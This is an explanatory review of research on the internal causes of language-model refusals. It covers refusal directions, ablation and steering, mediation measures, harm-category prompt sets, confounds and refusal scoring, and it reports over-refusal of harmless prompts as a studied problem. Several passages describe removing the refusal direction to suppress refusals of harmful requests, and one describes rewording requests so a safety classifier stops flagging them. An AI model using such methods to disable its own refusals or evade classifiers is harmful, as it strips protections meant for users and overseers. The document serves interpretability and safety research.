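# Causal Analysis of the Internal Concepts Behind Language Model Refusals

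## What it means for an internal concept to cause a refusal

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. A refusal is a reply that declines a request, such as one that begins "I can't help with" when someone asks for help with a phishing email. Most research on refusals concerns harmful requests, but models also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. Some studies count refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, and others use a second model to judge them.

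Researchers who study the causes of refusal want to know which of the numbers a model computes between the prompt and the reply cause it to refuse, and what those numbers represent. The same refusal can have different causes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, opens with the example of a model that may refuse a request either because it represents the request as toxic or because the request has some surface property that often accompanies toxic text, such as the mention of a demographic group. Models that refuse for these two different reasons would behave alike on ordinary test prompts, but on other prompts the one that relies on the surface property would refuse an innocent question about the group and answer a toxic request that doesn't mention the group.

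### From a prompt to activations and directions

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model turns each token into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta) and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's list on its own. Both parts add their output to the list and leave what was there in place. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as follows, where z^l is a token's list after layer l and z'^l is the halfway point inside the layer:

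z'^l = z^(l−1) + Attention^l(z^(l−1))

z^l = z'^l + MLP^l(z'^l)

Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token an activation. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the activation at the prompt's final token determines the probability of each possible first token of the reply. Attention in these models uses only the current and earlier tokens, so only activations at the last token of the request and the markers after it can reflect the whole request. Most studies of refusal measure activations there.

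A single number in an activation rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, since the same number may respond to capital letters, animals and digits. Researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a line in the space of possible activations along which some property, such as harmfulness, is thought to vary. A vector r of length 1 picks out the line, and the dot product x·r measures how far an activation x extends along it. A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more than d properties if their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory of this arrangement, called superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that a measurement along one direction also picks up every overlapping property present in the text.

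Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of strengths a₁, a₂, …, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum,

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant and each d is a direction from a learned dictionary. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and also penalises nonzero strengths, so the network has to describe each activation with a few dictionary entries. As *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, the dictionary holds many more entries than the activation has numbers. Yeo and colleagues used dictionaries 32 times as large as the activation for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and 8 times as large for Llama-3.1-8B.

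Researchers call each entry a feature. After training, a person or, more usually, another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a label for it, perhaps "violence". The training itself doesn't take into account what the model does with the feature. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature.

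### Correlation, causation and mediation

Suppose a researcher finds a direction along which refused prompts score high and answered prompts score low. Three claims might follow, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the concept can be read from the activations. This is a correlation, meaning that knowing the activation h improves a guess about whether the model refuses (p(refusal | h) ≠ p(refusal)). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its running example and argues that very little follows from such a finding. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both this activation and the refusal. The reading would then be accurate even though the activation itself had no effect on the refusal.

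An activation has a causal effect on refusal if changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. To test this, a researcher overwrites the activation h with a new value h̃ while the model runs, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and compares the refusal rate with the rate in unmodified runs. Causal theorists write this intervention as do(h := h̃) to distinguish setting a value from observing it. If the rates differ, that is evidence that intervening at this point in the model changes refusals on prompts like those tested.

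Mediation is a stronger claim than control. A variable is a mediator if, without any intervention, the prompt changes the variable and that change in turn changes the reply. A variable can control the reply without being a mediator. For example, a building's main breaker controls every lamp, but it usually isn't the reason a lamp goes dark.

Writers easily substitute one of these claims for another. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as asserting more than the method had established. They attribute this partly to the young field's unsettled vocabulary, in which "encodes" and "mediates" mean different things to different authors.

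Mediation does have a measure. Vig and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought it into research on language models from statistics, in a study of gender bias. It is the indirect effect, which Mueller and colleagues define as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of refusal, x is the prompt, z is the candidate mediator, z₁ is z's natural value on that prompt, and z₂ is the value the researcher substitutes. Yeo and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a request for the steps to build a bomb and an otherwise identical request about a cake. The researcher runs the model on the harmful request, replaces the activation at one layer with the activation from the harmless one, and checks whether the most likely first word moves from "I" (as in "I am sorry") towards "Here".

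For example, if the model refuses the harmful request with probability 0.9 and its harmless twin with probability 0.1, the total effect of changing the prompt is 0.8. If the probability of refusal falls to 0.3 when the model runs the harmful request with z held at its value from the harmless one, the indirect effect through z is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The remaining 0.2 reaches the output by routes that avoid z, and statisticians call it the direct effect. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) uses this version of the measure, which blocks every path into the mediator by fixing it at the value it would have had without the change to the input.

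The indirect effect depends heavily on the choice of z₂. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers sometimes use an average over many prompts, or zero, instead of the value from the harmless twin. If z₂ comes from the harmless twin, the indirect effect is the part of the prompt change's effect that passes through z. If neither prompt produces a value of zero, setting z to zero can change refusals more than switching prompts does through z.

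### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers often report interventions in terms of necessity and sufficiency, neither of which implies the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives working definitions: an activation is necessary for a behaviour if corrupting it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if restoring it brings the behaviour back in a run where it had been absent.

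Removing a representation and adding it can lead to different conclusions about whether it causes a refusal. Suppose one model refuses only if it represents the topic as dangerous and the user as asking for instructions. Removing either representation stops the refusal, so both are necessary, but adding just one to a prompt that has neither does not cause a refusal. Suppose a second model refuses if it represents the request as dangerous or as calling for professional advice. Adding either representation is enough to cause a refusal. If both are already present, removing one changes nothing because the other still triggers the refusal. A researcher who tested only by removal would conclude that neither mattered. Real networks do contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which, after one component was removed, others compensated for about 70% of its lost contribution.

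Joshi and colleagues want a stricter notion of necessity, in which an activation is necessary if the model would have replied differently to a particular prompt without it. In their view, an average over a test set does not settle this, though they still endorse testing in both directions as a practical step. Most papers on refusal use "necessary" more loosely, to mean that removing the activation lowers the refusal rate on some set of prompts.

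### The refusal direction

The best-known candidate for a cause of refusals comes from a simple subtraction. Take a set of prompts that the model refuses, usually harmful ones, and a set that it answers, usually harmless ones. Record the activation at one layer and one token position for every prompt, and average within each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

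r = (μ_refused − μ_answered) / ‖μ_refused − μ_answered‖

Researchers intervene on it in two ways. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

x' = x − (x·r)r

Steering adds a multiple of the direction, with a number α that sets the strength:

x' = x + αr

As a two-dimensional example, let x = (5, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The component of x along r is x·r = 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Ablation subtracts 3r = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r because 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0. Steering the original vector with α = 2 adds 2r = (1.2, 1.6) and gives (6.2, 1.6), which raises the component along r from 3 to 5.

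*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) applied both operations to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at a range of layers and token positions. They used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose the candidate that best suppressed refusals when removed and induced them when added, with little change to the model's other behaviour. They then tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Ablating the chosen direction throughout the model sharply reduced refusals of the harmful prompts, and adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless ones. They concluded that a single direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

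Many people were surprised that such a crude subtraction worked on 13 models from several developers, and the method became a standard starting point. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeats the ablation and reports that refusals of harmful prompts fell from 68% to 20%, with no refusals of harmless prompts before or after. The effect is large, but nearly three in ten of the original refusals remained, so the concept was necessary for most refusals rather than all of them. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, uses the same two formulas and adds random directions of matched size as a control, because a large enough change in any direction may disturb a model's replies.

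In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) writes that ablation suggests necessity only on the prompts tested, that steering suggests sufficiency only in the contexts tested, and that either can produce activations unlike any the model reaches by itself. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also use both formulas in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, but to test whether a direction is relevant "rather than to establish causal mediation". It is safer to describe the 2024 result as evidence of relevance too, despite the paper's title, because the ablation sets the component along r to zero, whereas measuring the indirect effect through r requires setting it to the value that a comparable harmless prompt would have produced.

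### What the model was responding to

Even perfect control over refusals would leave the meaning of r open, and the subtraction itself shows why. Suppose, as the simplest theory of superposition does, that an activation is a sum of feature directions w₁, w₂, …, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Averaging and subtracting then gives

μ_refused − μ_answered = Δ₁w₁ + Δ₂w₂ + …,

where each Δ is the difference between the two sets in the average strength of one feature. Every feature that differs between the sets goes into the result. Harmful prompts are more harmful than harmless ones, but they also have other topics and other vocabulary, and the model is about to refuse them. The refusal direction may mix all of these.

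Similarly, ablating one direction can change others that overlap with it. In the example above, suppose the first coordinate represents harmfulness. The researcher ablated a different direction, but because the two overlap, the harmfulness coordinate fell from 5 to 3.2. If the model then stopped refusing, the drop in harmfulness could be the reason.

When harm and refusal almost always occur together in a set of prompts, better statistics on those prompts will not separate them. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), the models complied with so few harmful requests in ordinary conversation that the study could not estimate a refusal axis reliably and used a harm axis instead. The two axes were closely aligned, with cosine similarities (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between 0.76 and 0.97 of the attainable ceiling. By contrast,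 *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity of only 0.16 in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS.

A model's representation of harm might feed a later representation of the decision to refuse. Strengthening either one would cause refusals, the first by making the model treat the request as dangerous and the second regardless of how the model had represented the request. The number of refusals would be the same in both cases, and Joad and colleagues found that adding directions from quite different kinds of refusal had nearly the same effect on refusal rates.

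Arditi and colleagues named the direction for its effect on the model's replies, but acknowledged that it might represent "harm", "danger", or something harder to name. To choose between these interpretations, a researcher needs prompts for which they lead to different predictions, such as harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

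## Prompt sets sorted by harm category, and what they can confound

Most researchers take such prompts from a few public collections that other groups built to measure how often models refuse dangerous requests. These collections sort prompts by harm category, the type of harm a prompt asks for. Researchers now also use the category labels in causal experiments, a use the collections' makers did not have in mind.

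### The main collections

*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) builds CatQA from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. Its 11 categories are illegal activity; child abuse; hate, harassment and violence; malware; physical harm; economic harm; fraud and deception; adult content; political campaigning; privacy violation; and tailored financial advice.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi et al., 2024) merged the categories of ten earlier datasets and split the vague ones to get 44 categories, with ten prompts in each. The earlier datasets had roughly three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm, so a refusal direction averaged over them would reflect fraud more than self-harm.

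WildGuardMix (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024, *WildGuard*) is much larger and includes replies as well as prompts. Some of its prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones. CoCoNot extends beyond safety to requests that are incomplete or indeterminate, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person ("humanizing" requests). The counts below for CoCoNot, XSTest and the four SORRY-Bench domains come from Joad and colleagues.

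| Set | Size | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 550 questions | 11 harm categories, each with 5 subcategories of 10 questions |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 prompts | 44 categories in 4 domains: hate speech (50 prompts), crimes and torts (190), inappropriate topics (150), unqualified advice (50) |
| CoCoNot | 6,526 prompts | Safety concerns (2,596), humanizing (1,500), incomplete (1,092), unsupported (1,049), indeterminate (289) |
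| WildGuardMix | About 92,000 labelled examples | 13 subcategories under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses |
| XSTest | 450 prompts | 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones |

Studies of refusal often use two other prompt sets, HarmBench and AdvBench, to test findings from different data. Yeo and colleagues, for example, tried their interventions on 100 prompts from each.

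XSTest and OR-Bench test for over-refusal. The safe prompts in XSTest resemble unsafe ones in ten ways. Some contain a word with two meanings, as in "How to kill a Python process?", and others use figurative language or ask about a historical event or a fictional character's private life.

The category boundaries are partly arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect a model's internal concepts to follow them. CatQA lists financial fraud under economic harm but phishing under fraud and deception, and it puts weapons and weapon making in different categories. Xie and colleagues point out that hate speech can be a crime in Germany, while the First Amendment often protects it in the United States.

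### Three uses of the labels

The most common use is to define the contrast from which a researcher extracts a concept. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, took the harmful and harmless prompts for each CatQA category c and subtracted the mean activations to get a category vector v_c. They did the same for a mixture of all the categories to get a general harm vector v_g. Removing the part of v_c that lies along v_g leaves what they call the category residual:

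ṽ_c = v_c − (v_c·v̂_g) v̂_g

where v̂_g is v_g scaled to length 1. The subtraction returns some vector for any way of sorting the prompts, including a random one, so the existence of a "fraud direction" is not a discovery. It takes a further test to show that the model uses it.

One such test is transfer. A researcher finds a concept using prompts from one category and checks whether changing it also affects refusals in another, as Yeo and colleagues did with sparse autoencoder features from CatQA. If refusals in the second category change too, the concept is probably not specific to the first.

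Labels can also help interpret the results of a method that didn't use them. Suppose a method extracts concepts after sorting prompts only by how likely the model is to refuse them, and one of these concepts is active mainly on prompts labeled as privacy. The labels can't have caused this match, so it is more informative than a privacy direction extracted from privacy prompts, although the concept could still represent the topic rather than the harm.

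### Why reading a category is not finding a cause

A model's activations contain a lot of information about harm categories. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear readout to recognise ten harm categories from the Aegis 2.0 dataset, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activation at the last token of the prompt. They trained it on 10,583 harmful prompts and tested it on 982 others. They measured AUROC, the probability that the readout scores a random prompt from a category higher than a random prompt from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect readout gives 1.

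At layer 22 of 28, chosen on separate validation prompts, the scores ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate, with an average of 0.937. With shuffled labels, the average fell to 0.497, so the readout had learned a real pattern related to the labels.

But the average was already 0.903 at the first layer. By then the last token has gathered information from the rest of the prompt only once, so the readout probably relies mostly on which words the prompt contains. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the link between labels and words. Every prompt in the test was harmful, so the readout only had to distinguish kinds of harmful requests, and checking for drug names and slurs might do that fairly well.

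Howard and colleagues also looked at when the model predicts the words of a refusal. For 17 refusals, they converted the activation at each layer into a ranking of possible next words. At the point where the model wrote "sorry", that word did not rank first before layer 22 in any of the 17. The harm category is readable some twenty layers before "sorry" becomes the top prediction, and before the model has produced any of the reply. The researchers caution that even the layer 22 result does not locate the decision to refuse.

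Harm in general is as easy to read from a model's activations as specific categories of harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports AUROC above 0.92 from early layers onward in three of four model families. In the fourth, Qwen2.5, AUROC with the same kind of linear readout dipped below 0.80 in the middle layers.

Codestral-Mamba-7B, a code-writing model that does not use attention, is the clearest case of a concept that can be read from a model without having the matching effect on its behaviour. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a linear readout separated harmful from harmless prompts in this model with an AUROC of 1.00, but the model rarely refuses anything. Amplifying its refusal direction had no effect at low strength and produced nonsense at high strength, without ever making it refuse. The paper attributes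 this to the model having received little safety training, which left hardly any refusal behaviour for the harm representation to trigger.

### What else differs between the prompts

A confound is a property that varies with the one under study, so that the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other. Topic is the obvious confound here, since prompts about fraud mention banks and invoices, and a "fraud direction" may represent finance. Park and colleagues tested for this by adding each category residual to harmless instructions and asking the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence often changed the answer to yes. Several others had little or no effect, and Park and colleagues conclude that these mostly represent the subject matter.

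Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and checked for topic in two ways. In one check, a language model labeled the subject of every prompt without being told its kind of refusal. Every kind covered many subjects, including politics and law. This rules out a one-to-one match between topic and kind of refusal, but the proportions of subjects still differed between kinds.

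Joad and colleagues then rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, rebuilt the direction from the rewritten prompts, and used it to steer Gemma-2-9B on 50 harmful requests. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals that cited the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26 of the 50. Three rewrites meant to invite safety refusals instead raised those from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two other rewrites didn't produce the intended change. They take this as evidence that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. However, only one of the six shifts is large, and the baseline was the unsteered model rather than the model steered with the original direction, so it is hard to say how much the rewriting contributed.

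Alarming words are a separate problem from topic, because a prompt can contain "kill" and be about software, or concern a crime without naming it. In an example from Joad and colleagues, a request that mentioned a crime drew a refusal on safety grounds, while a vaguer version without the word drew a request for clarification.

Sentence form can also be a confound. Every AdvBench prompt is an instruction, and the sample CatQA questions that Bhardwaj and colleagues print all begin "How can I". If a study's harmless prompts vary in form, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages will include sentence form. Form also affects whether models comply. When Xie and colleagues rephrased their instructions as questions, six of eight models complied less often, by up to 13 percentage points. Technical vocabulary made all eight comply more often, by 8 to 19 points. Wording affects even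 dedicated safety classifiers. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) persuasively reworded requests that Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, had flagged as unsafe. The classifier flagged only 11% of the new versions.

Joad and colleagues took only prompts that a model should decline from CoCoNot and SORRY-Bench. They took the harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, so each resulting direction also contains any difference in style between WildGuardMix and the dataset it was paired with. This may have affected their results for Gemma-2-9B, where the direction from CoCoNot's safety prompts had cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.89 with the four SORRY-Bench directions, but only 0.66 with the safety direction built entirely from WildGuardMix prompts. Differences in content could also explain the gap.

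Finally, researchers often drop the categories that a model seldom refuses. Yeo and colleagues kept only the 7 of 11 CatQA categories that the model refused more than 80% of the time. This is reasonable for an experiment that tries to remove refusals, since the model has to refuse in the first place. But refusal rates vary widely between categories. Across the 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested, compliance averaged 9% to 11% for harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, while most models readily gave legal advice. Dropping the seldom-refused categories therefore removes many of the harmful requests that the model answers, which are the prompts that could show whether a direction represents harm or refusal.

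### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two prompts that are alike except in the property under study. Suppose that an activation is the sum of a part for topic (t), a part for sentence form (s) and, if the request is harmful, a part for harm (h). For two unrelated prompts, one harmful and one not, the difference is

(t₁ + s₁ + h) − (t₂ + s₂) = (t₁ − t₂) + (s₁ − s₂) + h.

If the two prompts share a topic and a form, the first two terms vanish and only h remains.

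*Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) created an early set of matched prompts by using GPT-4 to make each CatQA question harmless with as few changes as possible. Park and colleagues assembled 100 pairs for each CatQA category, 20 from each subcategory. In one pair, both prompts ask for a plan for a hidden indoor growing operation, one for an illegal crop and the other for heirloom tomatoes.

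It isn't always possible to change so little. Another of their pairs contrasts a post that demeans an ethnic group with one that celebrates it, which changes the sentiment as well as the harm. Their financial advice example pairs a request for a personal investment plan with a request for a general explanation, so the two differ in the kind of answer requested. A direction computed from such pairs could represent hostility or personal advice instead of harm.

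Matching harmful and harmless prompts perfectly on topic and form still doesn't separate harm from refusal. Park and colleagues kept a pair only if the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so every difference they averaged was also between a refused prompt and an answered one. Sets like XSTest help with a different confound, vocabulary, because their safe prompts keep the alarming words but remove the harm. If these prompts score as high as unsafe ones on a supposed harmfulness direction, the direction is probably tracking vocabulary.

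Researchers can also use a single pair of prompts, without averaging, by copying activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on the other, as in Yeo and colleagues' bomb and cake example.

### How studies decide what counts as a refusal

The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search the reply for fixed phrases. Park and colleagues lowercase the reply and count it as a refusal if it contains any of ten strings, such as "i'm sorry", "i cannot" or "advise against". This takes almost no computation, and anyone can reproduce it exactly. The alternative is to have a language model judge the reply, either a general one with written instructions or a smaller one trained for the task, such as WildGuard, which Rao and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix.

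Three studies compared these methods with human labels. Two used Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures agreement beyond chance, and one used F1, which combines the share of flagged replies that are refusals with the share of refusals that the method flags. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement.

| Scoring method | Xie and colleagues (κ) | Rao and colleagues (F1) | Joad and colleagues (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
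| Fixed phrases | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| WildGuard | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 or GPT-4o with instructions | 0.79 | 0.98 | not tested |
| Small models trained on Xie and colleagues' own labels | 0.81 | not tested | not tested |

Phrase matching did worse than WildGuard in each comparison, but the size of the gap depends on which replies are being classified. Xie and colleagues included replies to prompts in cipher, slang and several languages. Joad and colleagues used XSTest and left out the 49 of 450 replies on which their annotators disagreed. Many of those replies asked for clarification or helped only in part.

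The disagreement is partly about what counts as a refusal. Xie and colleagues count any reply that gives no real help with the request, including gibberish. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) instead instructs its judge to count garbled replies as non-refusals unless they clearly decline. In steering experiments, an intervention strong enough to reduce the model's output to gibberish would therefore seem to cause refusals under the first rule and eliminate them under the second.

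The absence of a refusal also doesn't mean that the model gave a harmful answer. Yeo and colleagues found phrase matching adequate for detecting refusals but unreliable for detecting compliance, so they used a HarmBench classifier to look for harmful content. Such a classifier can't replace a refusal judge, because refusing to explain how to stop a Python process and explaining it are both harmless replies.

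A third method doesn't require a full reply. Researchers add up the probabilities of first tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as the "I" that Yeo and colleagues used. This gives a continuous number, which suits measurements of indirect effects because an intervention may lower the probability of refusal without changing the most likely reply. But "I" also begins "I can help", and the choice of tokens affects the result. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors* therefore compared three lists against the model's actual refusals before using any of them. The first had four apologetic openings, the second added "I", "As", "No" and "My", and the third also subtracted the probability of openings that signal compliance.

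Any method that relies on how a reply begins will miss some refusals. Howard and colleagues collected 8,512 refusals from seven models and checked them against a long list of refusal openings, some of them learned from each model's own replies. The list missed 715, or about 8%. Most of these opened by deflecting the request, objecting to it, or refusing in words the list didn't include, while 31 began as if to comply and declined later. The list missed 20% of the refusals from Qwen2.5-7B and under 3% of those from Llama-3.1-8B, so a comparison of the two models based on the list would be biased.

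Phrase lists also go out of date. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models released at different times. Models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%. One quoted refusal, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, begins "I'm not going to help with this", which contains none of Park and colleagues' ten phrases.

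Most causal studies of refusal use small open models from 2023 to 2025, and for these the list of old refusal phrases still works fairly well. Howard and colleagues found that 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B on one benchmark opened with "I'm sorry, but I". On newer models, using the same list could give a low refusal rate for a model that refuses often. Even within a single experiment, an intervention that only stopped the model from apologising would look as though it had stopped the model from refusing.

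## When the concepts behind a behaviour can be recovered without labels

Most of the methods described so far can find a concept only if someone has thought of it in advance and sorted prompts by it. An alternative is to record only what the model does with each prompt and work backwards to the concepts. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this and argues that it recovers the right concepts under two assumptions.

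### Why good prediction does not single out the causes

Suppose a model's refusals depend on two concepts, a and b, and an encoder (here, a function that computes concepts from activations) outputs them as two numbers. A second encoder that outputs a + b and a − b carries the same information, because the sum of its outputs is 2a and their difference is 2b. Researchers can therefore predict anything from the second encoder that they can predict from the first. But changing one output of the second encoder while holding the other fixed changes both concepts, and no simple label fits either output.

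Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, apart from harmless differences. For example, an encoder that lists concept b before concept a, or measures a in different units, still separates the two concepts.

This problem is common in research on neural networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on simple logic functions so that they could list every candidate explanation of the networks' behaviour. In each kind of search they tried, several explanations fitted equally well. *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that infinitely many autoencoders can rebuild the same data equally well.

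*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a similar argument about steering. Some directions in an activation have almost no effect on later layers, so adding one of them to a steering vector barely changes the output. In tests on two chat models, two extraction methods produced vectors for the same trait with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the vectors had similar effects on the replies. Their effects would also be similar if neither vector did much, so the mathematical argument is more convincing than the experiment.

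### Behaviour classes and differentiating concepts

Goyal and colleagues first sort prompts into m behaviour classes by how the model responds. An expert can define the classes, or an algorithm can cluster the prompts by the model's output probabilities. For refusals, each class is a range of refusal probabilities.

They then assume a high-level model, a simplified account of the language model in which each prompt has values z = (z₁, …, z_d) for d concepts, and these values alone determine the prompt's class. They aim to train an encoder whose outputs ẑ match z.

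Their running example is a language model that reads a short biography and says whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually says yes for lawyers and doctors and no for painters and teachers. For occupations in between, such as accountants and lecturers, it says yes more often for men. Two concepts, gender and occupation level, therefore produce four behaviour classes:

| Class | Occupation level | Gender |
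|---|---|---|
| High | High-income | Either |
| Medium, men | Medium-income | Man |
| Medium, women | Medium-income | Woman |
| Low | Low-income | Either |

The central definition relies on swaps. Take one prompt from class k and one from class l, and replace the value of a single concept in the first prompt with its value in the second. A concept is a causal differentiating concept between the two classes if it meets two conditions:

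- **Sufficient:** for at least one such pair of prompts, swapping this concept moves the first prompt into class l.
- **Necessary:** for every such pair, swapping any other single concept fails to do so.

Gender meets both conditions for the two medium classes. Changing a female accountant to a male one moves the biography from one class to the other, whereas swapping occupation levels has no effect because both classes have medium-level occupations. Occupation meets both conditions for the high and low classes.

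"Necessary" has a narrow meaning here, since the condition rules out other single concepts but not combinations of them. The swaps take place only in the hypothetical high-level model, and the method never changes the language model's activations. Without interventional evidence, the conclusion that the language model uses the recovered concepts depends on the assumptions.

### The two assumptions

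The first assumption is that behaviour is logit-linear in the concepts:

p(class c | z) ∝ exp(w_c · z)

Each class has a list of weights w_c, and its score is the weighted sum of the concept values. The probability of a class is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of the exponentiated scores of all classes. Goyal and colleagues motivate this by noting that language models compute next-token probabilities from the final activation in the same way.

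In the income example, let gender be 0.5 for a man and −0.5 for a woman, and let occupation be 1, 0 or −1 for high, medium or low. Suitable weights are (0, 6) for the high class, (6, 0) for medium-income men, (−6, 0) for medium-income women and (0, −6) for the low class. A medium-income man has z = (0.5, 0), so the four scores are 0, 3, −3 and 0, and his own class gets a probability of about 0.91.

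The second assumption is that every concept is the causal differentiating concept for at least one pair of classes. Goyal and colleagues infer from this that, for each concept, there are two prompts in different classes whose concept values differ only in that coordinate:

z_l = z_k + δ, where δ has one nonzero entry.

This inference also requires the data to contain a prompt with the swapped values, because the definition concerns hypothetical swaps. If every accountant in the data were a man, the model might still treat female accountants differently, but no pair of biographies would show it.

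These pairs resemble the matched pairs that researchers write by hand, except that the method has to find them. The two texts in a pair need to match only on the concepts that affect behaviour, so two biographies can form a pair even if they share almost no words.

### The training objective

The objective has two parts. The first trains a small network to reduce the language model's final-layer activation to d numbers, called the bottleneck, and a linear predictor to estimate the behaviour class from them. Because d is much smaller than the number of values in the activation, training tends to keep information that helps predict the class and discard the rest.

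The second part is a contrastive term, which compares prompts from different classes. For a pair of classes k and l, training chooses a shift δ̂ with one nonzero coordinate and looks for a prompt in each class that makes

‖ẑ_l − ẑ_k − δ̂‖²

as small as possible. In practice, the code takes a prompt from one class, samples five from the other and keeps the closest match. The chosen shifts must together cover all d coordinates, since otherwise the encoder could satisfy the term by putting every difference into the same one.

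Rotating the axes of the income example by 45 degrees shows why the second part is needed. The rotation turns (z₁, z₂) into ((z₁ − z₂)/√2, (z₁ + z₂)/√2). If the weights rotate too, every score stays the same. The medium-income man moves to about (0.35, 0.35) and the weights for his class become about (4.24, 4.24), so his score is still 3. The bottleneck's predictions are therefore exactly as good as before, but the differences between people look different:

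| Change | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-income woman to medium-income man | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Medium-income man to high-income man | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| High-income woman to medium-income man | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |

Changing only gender now changes both coordinates. Shifting a single rotated coordinate cannot turn one medium class into the other, so the contrastive term penalises the rotated axes for that pair.

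The last row is a problem for the method, though. A high-income woman and a medium-income man differ in both concepts but in only one rotated coordinate. The rotated axes allow a one-coordinate match for four of the six pairs of classes, all except the pair of medium classes and the pair of high and low. The original axes allow a match for all six, so an objective that covers every pair favours them, while one that covers only a few pairs might not.

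### What the theorems say

Theorem 1 uses only the logit-linear assumption. If the bottleneck and predictor reproduce the true class probabilities, the encoder recovers the concepts up to an affine map:

ẑ = Az + b

Here the matrix A may mix the concepts and b shifts them by a constant. The rotation above is one such map.

The proof compares the log odds of the classes. Write q_c for the predictor's weights for class c, and choose one class as a reference, labelled 0. If the predicted and true probabilities agree, then for every other class

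(q_c − q_0) · ẑ = (w_c − w_0) · z.

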